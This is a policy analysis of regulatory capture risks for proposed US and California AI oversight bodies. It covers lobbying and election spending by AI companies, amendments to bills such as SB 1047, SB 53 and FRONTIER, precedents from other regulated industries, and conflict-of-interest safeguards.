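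### Information and shared outlook

In Stigler's theory, officials and politicians trade favours for votes, money or jobs. Later writers have described how an industry can win over officials who are acting in good faith.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly and a few rich companies know much more than their regulator. Officials who realise they don't understand the technology ask people who do, and in AI many of those people work for the dominant companies. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described a related problem, in which companies submit more complex material than officials can handle, though the law requires them to consider it. If a developer answered a draft testing standard with 5,000 pages of results, a small oversight body might have to rely on the company's own summary.

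Officials may also come to think like the industry they regulate. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) suggests that this happened to American bank regulators before 2008. People tend to agree with those they see as members of their own group, those of higher status and those they know, and bankers had an advantage in all three respects. In 2003 a federal bank regulator proposed rules that would shield national banks from more state laws. It received more than 2,700 letters, and most of them, excluding form letters, opposed the plan. It made some changes but kept the main part.

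Even so, Kwak doesn't think anyone can prove that financial deregulation as a whole resulted from capture. Supporters of deregulation plausibly argued that it would make credit cheaper, and a policy that was reasonable when officials chose it can still turn out badly.

### How to tell capture from influence

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture too readily. They think a convincing claim of capture should do three things:

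- say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for others to show that the claim is wrong;
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to cause this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires the diversion to be consistent or repeated. A motive isn't enough, and neither is an industry's benefit from a rule. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to try to abolish the federal railroad commission, predicting that it would move toward the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

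They accept that their test will miss some real cases. It is probably weakest on shared outlook, which leaves few records of anyone's intentions.

The public interest is also hard to define. On ProMarket, Carpenter suggests asking whether industry has led officials away from what Congress intended when it passed a law. This test would work well for an AI office that ignored its own statute. But it can't detect capture of the legislature, because if companies had obtained a weak law, that law would become the standard.

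Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose lobbying halves the cost of the rule in the example to $1 billion. If the weaker rule still produced $1.5 billion in benefits, society would be $500 million better off than with no rule, and Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture. If the benefits fell to $600 million, the rule would do more harm than good, which they call strong capture. Strong capture is a reason to repeal the rule or replace it completely, while weak capture is only a reason to repair it.

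### Weaker rules or fewer rivals?

The developers in the example oppose the rule, but a small change in the assumptions would make them support it. Suppose a new competitor would take $600 million in profit from each of them but can't afford the $400 million cost of compliance. By keeping that competitor out, the rule would leave each existing developer $200 million better off. The public would get safer models but would probably pay more for them.

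Under capture theory, established companies may either try to weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture", or seek strict rules that keep rivals out, as Stigler expected. Carpenter and Moss think that most of the plausible American cases of recent decades involve weakening rules, and they mention federal preemption of state law as a favourite method.

| Evidence | If companies want weaker rules | If companies want to keep rivals out |
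|---|---|---|
| Changes they request | Fewer duties and lower penalties for themselves | Costly duties that also apply to small companies |
| Exemptions for small developers | They accept them, or try to qualify | They oppose them |
| State laws | They want a milder federal law to replace them | They want the strictest rules to apply everywhere |
| After the law takes effect | Officials rarely enforce it | Fewer new companies enter the market |

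**Exemptions for small developers.** Most of the American bills put the heaviest duties on the largest companies. FRONTIER, for example, requires a licensed verifier only for developers in its top tier. Established companies trying to exclude start-ups would want close to the opposite.

Costly rules can still favour large companies without anyone intending it. For example, the economist Sam Peltzman says the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many small banks to leave the market (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). But frontier AI is already so expensive that compliance adds little to the total. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they would add at most 3% to what a company in FRONTIER's middle tier must already have spent on AI. Pre-release approval could be a bigger barrier, because a start-up with one model may run out of money during a six-month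 wait that Google could easily survive.

Exempting small companies doesn't prove that a law serves the public. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest got 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small companies having more influence in politics than in the market. In AI, an exemption can also help a company that is small only by comparison with its rivals. Two experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) brought up Mistral, a French developer. Cédric O, a former senior French official, helped found the company and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. If the exempted models are dangerous, such a provision weakens the law.

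**Companies that ask for regulation.** In 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. Many critics accused OpenAI of trying to shut out competitors, though the proposal would have left most start-ups alone. OpenAI's later blueprint would let the government test models but not block them. This fits the prediction that companies seek weak oversight better than the prediction that they seek to shut out competitors.

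Anthropic is harder to classify. It has asked for stricter rules than OpenAI has, including for itself. In 2025 it proposed federal transparency rules that would exempt smaller developers, which is evidence that it isn't trying to exclude start-ups. It might still gain an advantage over large rivals that spend less on safety. One of Wei and colleagues' experts, a former congressional staffer, suggested that big companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to pay for it too. The best evidence against this explanation would be Anthropic's support for an expensive duty that it doesn't yet meet. Its draft bill on emergency orders is evidence for the explanation, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could halt a model.

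So far, the American evidence better fits the prediction that capture weakens regulation, because the changes that companies and trade groups have won mostly reduce duties on large developers.

### What 17 interviews found in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, five researchers, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

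| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Controlling information, for example by withholding details about models | 9 |
| High social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

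None of the experts said that companies were trying to shape the structure of regulatory bodies, but this finding is now out of date. Legislators had barely begun to propose such bodies for frontier AI at the time, and companies have since taken positions on who should test models, who should be able to stop them and who should pay the auditors.

The interviews are useful evidence about how influence works, but they record opinions from a small sample, and the table of channels may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has already happened.

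*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 examples in 100 news articles written around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common patterns included arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and violating existing laws or interpreting them in disputed ways. Many of these examples would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that argues against a rule is trying to influence policy, but this isn't capture if officials ignore it. Counting examples in news stories also can't show how common a practice is, because journalists write more about conflict than about routine meetings.

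### Lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic have rapidly increased their federal lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million, almost twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost three times as much, according to Financial Times figures in Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). In the next three months, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, all company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in that title is a watchdog group's total, which is higher than the sum of the three because the companies use different accounting methods.

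Older technology companies still spend as much or more on lobbying. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Lobbying about AI also extends well beyond the developers. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that more than 500 organisations lobbied the federal government about AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as in the same period of 2023.

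American lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company raised but not what it asked for. The subjects in OpenAI's filing for the third quarter of 2026 include AI safety oversight and cybersecurity tests of frontier models, but OpenAI could have been asking for a stronger testing centre or a weaker one.

The results also don't look much like capture. AI companies tried and failed to get Congress to bar state AI laws. Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy. The companies got a voluntary accord instead of binding rules in September 2026, but President Trump already favoured self-policing, so it is hard to know how much their lobbying contributed.

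### Election money

AI companies' executives and investors spent far more on the 2026 elections than the companies spent on lobbying. Most of the election money went through two networks of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The spending totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

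| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Best-known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

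Other counts are lower. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found $79 million of spending across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The condition may make little difference if the gift frees other donations for the network to spend on campaigns.

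Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races backed losing candidates. For example, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost.

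The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for the House in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The spending against Bores may have been more useful as a warning to other legislators. Carpenter and Moss list threats of political retaliation as one way an industry can capture policy. Successful threats are hard to detect because the legislator never proposes the bill.

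The bills contain no sign that members of Congress were frightened. After the elections, Trahan rewrote FRONTIER to let states keep stricter laws, the opposite of what Leading the Future wanted, and other members proposed two stronger bills. Wiener also won his House seat with Public First's help.

Donations to the sponsors of AI bills are equally hard to interpret. Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte, FRONTIER's original Republican sponsor, in his primary. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the super PAC praised "proven legislative champions", which suggests it chose him for views he already held. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that AI money also paid for advertisements supporting Celeste Maloy before her primary. Six months later she co-sponsored the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three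 leading bills. Showing that money changed either member's position would require evidence that the member had planned to act differently.

### Staff who change sides

People have moved both ways between government and the AI industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the federal AI task force, and Sriram Krishnan, who became a White House AI adviser in 2025, both came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the testing centre that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

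These cases show that the two sides know each other well, which Kwak would regard as a condition for capture. They don't show whether anyone changed a decision to please a past or future employer, or how common such moves are. Testing for either would mean following everyone who left an oversight body over several years and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who stayed.

Ties to a company can also count against an official, as Collin Burns's ties to Anthropic did when the White House removed him from CAISI. The White House kept former investors in other AI companies, so it probably objected to Anthropic in particular.

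In 2024, experts consulted by Wei and colleagues disagreed about how much the revolving door already mattered in AI. Some said it was common in Congress, where AI companies had hired lobbying firms that employed former staffers. Several expected the problem to grow once regulators existed, because a company would pay well for someone who had helped write the rules it had to follow and knew the people enforcing them.

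### Bills that changed after companies objected

SB 1047 is the clearest example of a single company changing an oversight body. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill only with amendments. It asked him to drop the planned Frontier Model Division and to limit the state's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. In August Wiener removed the division, gave its work to an existing agency and narrowed the power to sue. He acknowledged that Anthropic had proposed several of the changes. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

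This is strong evidence of influence, because the request, the change and the sponsor's explanation are all on record. It is weaker evidence of capture, because the same amendments strengthened the Board of Frontier Models, leaving a final design that was not clearly worse for the public.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But the amendments also strengthened oversight by adding the office for frontier developers in the Department of Financial Services.

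SB 53 comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, with evidence for every part of it. The governor's expert group had recommended outside assessment of developers, which is a reasonable, if debatable, standard for the public interest. Legislators then dropped compulsory audits and weakened the bill in other ways to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee's own record.

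The changes to SB 53 may not have been capture. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill the year before, so he may have been willing to sign only a weaker one. There were also few qualified auditors in 2025, and legislators could reasonably have decided to wait for more. Even if the changes were capture, they were weak capture, because California is better off with SB 53's published frameworks and incident reports than with no law.

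One bill also isn't enough to establish a pattern. Legislators removed audit requirements from other California AI bills too, which strengthens the case for capture. But establishing capture would require evidence of who asked for those removals and whether legislators had their own reasons for making them. The same evidence is missing for the removal of SB 813's commission.

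## Rules against capture and their record in other industries

Legislators can write rules against capture into the law that creates an oversight body. Other industries have used most of these rules for decades, with mixed results.

### Separating promotion from regulation

An agency that must promote an industry may be lax in regulating its safety. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. At public hearings in the early 1970s on emergency cooling systems for reactors, some of the government's own experts doubted that the commission's standards were adequate. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Its regulators moved to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its research and promotion work went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

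Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC had inherited its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission, which probably helps explain the old philosophy's influence.

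More recently, critics have made the opposite complaint, that the NRC is too slow and cautious. A regulator with no interest in growth gets more blame for accidents than for reactors that nobody builds. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, had a similar conflict because it leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one of its royalty programmes had accepted gifts from the industry. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, the agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

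Within weeks the Interior Secretary ordered the agency split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. The split removed a conflict of duties but did not give the safety bureau the skills it lacked. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in investigation and enforcement.

The offshore case is the closer match for AI because the new bodies all still answered to the Interior Secretary, just as FRONTIER's Under Secretary would answer to a Commerce Secretary who also promotes American exports. California's SB 813 would have avoided this conflict by putting its commission in a new agency for business regulation and consumer protection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Governor Newsom chose Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to run that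 agency.

### Limiting what the regulated company decides

Aircraft manufacturers know their designs better than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does, so the FAA lets some of the manufacturers' employees check compliance on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a signal from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but the safety assessment it gave the FAA still described the weaker version. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

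After an investigation, a House committee reported in 2020 that a little over 40 FAA staff had been overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with these employees' work. The FAA also has to examine new safety-critical features itself before it can delegate them. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law found that Boeing's revised system still made retaliation against these employees possible.

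Verifiers under FRONTIER, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would be outside firms, so the change to MCAS is the more useful warning for AI. AI developers also change models after someone has assessed them. FRONTIER partly addresses this by requiring a verifier to tell the government within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But the bill's July text only requires the developer to answer the verifier's requests, not to report changes to a model it uses internally.

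Congress could add that duty and copy the FAA's rule on new features. Government staff would examine anything unfamiliar, such as the first model able to run a research project alone, and leave repeat assessments to verifiers. FRONTIER lets verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment and sensibly applies the same conflict-of-interest rules to subcontractors. Otherwise, a developer's consultant could test that developer's models.

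### Fees and deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees to review their products. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. In 2002, the General Accounting Office reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in 1986–1992 to 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000.

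The deadlines may still have led to some hurried decisions. In 2008, the capture scholar Daniel Carpenter and two coauthors, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs it approved at other times. The estimate is imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and FDA staff disputed the data.

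Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had also gained patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs the FDA later withdrew had lost them at most 56,000. Both studies could be right, because a few bad approvals can do less harm than years of delay for everyone.

That balance may not carry over to AI. Researchers can count the patients who would have died waiting for a drug, but it is harder to say what people lose if a chatbot arrives a month late. A dangerous drug harms mainly the people who take it, while a model that helps someone build a weapon could harm people who never used it. If a testing law gives officials 30 days, Carpenter's finding is a reason to watch what they approve just before the deadline.

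The way the FDA's fees are set may give the industry more influence. The fees expire every five years, and the agency negotiates new terms with the companies before Congress renews them. FRONTIER would charge large developers a fee only to cover the cost of registering them. If Congress wanted developers to pay for testing too, it could write a permanent fee into the law and leave the deadlines out of any negotiation.

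### Waiting periods and share bans

Officials may go easy on a company that could hire them. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of this among American patent examiners. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later employed them, and other inventors cited those patents less often, which suggests the patents were weaker.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showed nearly the opposite pattern. In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal found that lawyers who later joined firms defending SEC targets had, on average, enforced the law more aggressively. Law firms want to hire people who have won difficult cases. But the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

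Visibility may explain the difference. A lawsuit shows everyone how good a lawyer is, but few people besides the company that benefits notice a generous patent decision. An AI evaluator whose reports stay secret is more like a patent examiner. Publishing test results would let evaluators build a reputation for finding problems, which might be worth more to them than one developer's gratitude.

Companies can also benefit from hiring former regulators in ways that help the public. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found in 2017 that financial firms took less risk after hiring them. But companies also pay for access. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, although they knew as much about policy as before.

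A waiting period reduces the value of those contacts. Under general federal law, senior officials can't lobby their old department for a year after leaving, and no former official can ever represent a company in a specific case they worked on. They can still take a job at the company immediately. An evaluator could test OpenAI's models in the spring and advise its lobbyists in the summer, provided the evaluator stopped working on OpenAI once the job talks began.

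Federal officials also can't work on a matter that affects their own investments, but the rule usually exempts holdings of up to $15,000 in listed companies. Some agencies are stricter. The NRC, for example, bars many of its staff from owning shares in nuclear companies.

A full ban on owning industry shares avoids forcing officials to sell after a conflict arises, when they may already have secret information. Rajgopal and Roger White reported in 2014 that SEC employees had sold shares at suspiciously good times, including shortly before enforcement actions. The SEC replied that its rules had forced staff to sell before they joined an investigation. If so, a rule meant to prevent conflicts led employees to profit from secret information. An AI oversight body could avoid this by banning employees from owning shares in developers, chipmakers and cloud companies from their first day. Federal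 law already lets officials defer the tax on sales required by conflict-of-interest rules.

### A paid advocate for the public

Most American states have an office that represents customers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. The office's lawyers and economists can question the company's witnesses and present their own evidence. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators in states with such an office allowed electricity companies lower returns. The offices may not explain the whole difference, since states that care more about consumers are probably more likely to create them.

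A public advocate would be most useful in AI proceedings where only the developer can now make its case. FRONTIER lets a developer contest an emergency order but gives nobody a similar right to argue that the Secretary should issue one or keep it in place. An advocate with a security clearance and access to the confidential files could make that argument.

A public advocate for AI would have a harder job than one for electricity customers, most of whom want lower bills. People want AI models to be both safe and useful, so the advocate could end up on either side of a dispute. Congress could tell the office to argue for safety and leave the developer to describe the benefits. Ten staff would cost about $3.5 million a year at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 each.

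### Published contacts, outside audits and the courts

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told regulators to write the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading with their own money. Several agencies published lists of their meetings about the rule, which didn't stop the lobbying but let outsiders measure it. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec used the lists to show that financial companies, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for more than 90% of the meetings.

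An AI oversight body's list of outside contacts should record what each visitor asked for, which federal lobbying disclosures leave out. It should also include contacts from the White House, because a developer that can't persuade the regulator may try the president, who can now dismiss the regulator.

Outside auditors can find problems that an agency ignores. The Interior Department's inspector general exposed the gifts at the offshore agency two years before Deepwater Horizon. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's supervision of delegated work in 2011 and 2015, before the 737 MAX crashes. The warnings were accurate, but the agencies did too little. Auditors would have more effect if the law required the agency to publish a plan and a deadline for fixing each problem.

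FRONTIER would have the GAO study the private verifiers every year, but would not have it study the Under Secretary who licenses them. The Secretary would report to Congress twice a year on emergency orders and any court cases about them. Those reports would help Congress, but the Secretary would be describing their own decisions.

Judicial review can protect the public when an agency gives in to an industry. In 1981 the federal road safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not justified its decision. The government issued a new rule the next year. The agency later estimated that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

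That case was possible because there was a formal decision to challenge and because rich plaintiffs gained from safer cars. AI might have similar plaintiffs, such as companies that insure against cyberattacks. But in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges usually can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so a court could probably do nothing if a Secretary never suspended a dangerous model.

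Congress could change this by letting the public advocate or a state attorney general ask for an emergency order and requiring a written answer that a court could review. The deadline for that answer could be 14 days, the same as for a developer's request to lift an order.

### Which safeguards the AI bills include

The table compares the bills' provisions with these remedies. Its last column is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the two newest bills, and a dash marks a point that their comparison doesn't cover.

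| Safeguard | SB 1047 board, final text | SB 813 commission, July 2026 text | FRONTIER, July text | MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from promotion | Independent of the Department of Technology, but in the agency that would plan a public AI computing cluster | In the Business and Consumer Services Agency | None; in Commerce | Both in Commerce |
| Who checks developers | Outside auditors, under binding state rules | Private auditors, using the commission's standards | Outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the top tier | MONITOR: private verifiers. SAFE: government evaluators |
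| Fees on developers | Not specified | Not specified | For the cost of registration only | — |
| Ban on financial interests for members or the head | Yes, in any regulated entity | Not specified | Not specified | — |
| Waiting period after leaving | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | — |
| Public advocate | Not specified | No separate office; seats for civil society and workers | Not specified | — |
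| Published contacts | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | — |
| Outside audit of the body | Not specified | Not specified | GAO reports on verifiers only | — |
| Court review of the body's decisions | Not specified | Not specified | Emergency orders, once final | — |

Some general rules would still apply where an entry reads "Not specified." Federal ethics law would cover FRONTIER's Under Secretary, and companies could challenge the Under Secretary's regulations in court under general administrative law. California also bars many former state officials from lobbying their old agency for a year. But these bills mostly rely on rules that Congress and the state wrote for government in general, where an agency rarely depends on half a dozen companies for both its information and its staff's best job offers.

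FRONTIER would require verifiers to disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The person who signs each assessment would have to certify that the verifier had no conflicts of interest. The bill sets none of these requirements for the Under Secretary. Similarly, SB 813 would have had its commission consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to suspend an auditor, but it set no conflict rules for the commission's own members.

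SB 1047 did better on investments, but its ban would have ended with a member's term. The California Legislature's final text set no waiting period, so a member could have joined a developer the month after voting on the auditing rules.

Rotating SAFE's evaluators could help stop them from growing too close to the companies they work inside. The NRC normally moves its resident inspectors after no more than seven years at one site. AI evaluators should probably move sooner, perhaps every year or two, with some overlap so the next person can learn the company's systems.

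### Independence and a small pool of experts

Strict conflict-of-interest rules exclude people an oversight body needs. Suppose 300 people in the country could lead a test for loss of control. Of these, 200 work for developers, 60 left a developer more than two years ago, and 40 have never worked for one. If one in ten would take a government job, a body that could hire from all three groups would get 30 people. Requiring a two-year wait after leaving a developer would cut that to ten, and banning anyone who had ever worked for one would cut it to four.

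*The frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, an online analysis of FRONTIER, mentions Paul Christiano's recent departure from CAISI, the government's testing centre. Christiano, one of the field's best-known safety researchers, left OpenAI in 2021 and joined the centre in 2024. A required two-year wait after leaving an AI company would have let him join, but a permanent ban would have kept him out.

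The FDA has already had to decide how far to limit conflicts of interest on its advisory committees, whose members vote on whether to recommend new drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings and found that at least one member or consultant had disclosed a conflict at 73% of them. Excluding these people would often have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but it would not have changed which side had the majority. In 2007 Congress made the FDA let fewer experts with conflicts take part. The FDA then had trouble filling seats, and Congress dropped the limits in 2012.

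Some financial conflicts seem to matter more than others. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) found that FDA advisory committee members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, while members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. An AI oversight body might therefore worry less about a consultant who has advised four developers than about one who depends on a single developer.

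**Academic hires.** Professors can offer expertise without being on a developer's payroll. Three of the four experts Random Lengths News names as advisers on California's November recommendations are academics. But they were advising on policy, and few professors have had the computing power to train or test a frontier model. Academics also aren't always independent. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) studied computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

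Higher pay would widen the pool of candidates and make it easier for staff to turn down a developer's offer. The SEC lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000, and Congress then let it pay as much as the bank regulators. Turnover fell, although the weaker job market after the dot-com crash probably helped. The gap between government and industry pay is much larger in AI than in finance.

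Recusal is the least burdensome way to guard against conflicts of interest among evaluators hired from AI developers. Federal ethics rules normally keep new employees away from specific cases involving their former employer for a year. If an oversight body supervises six developers, a former Anthropic engineer could work on the other five during that year. The engineer would first have to sell any Anthropic shares, because a bad result for OpenAI could raise their value.

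Recusal works less well for the person in charge. An Under Secretary who had to stay out of every decision about Anthropic would leave a deputy to handle one of the most important companies. It makes sense to set the strictest rules for the few people who make final decisions. Evaluators could join straight from a developer if they sold their shares and stayed away from its cases, and outside advisers could disclose their ties. FRONTIER already allows expert panels to advise on verifiers' licences, and these panels could include people who would never qualify as officials.

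An oversight body loses less expertise by making people wait after they leave than by making them wait before they join, but a wait after leaving can deter recruits. To make it easier to accept, the government could keep paying senior staff for a year after they leave if they agreed not to work for a developer. At the Institute for Progress's assumed salary of $195,200, five departures a year would cost just under $1 million. That is about a tenth of CAISI's appropriation, so Congress might limit the offer to people who had decided cases or led tests.
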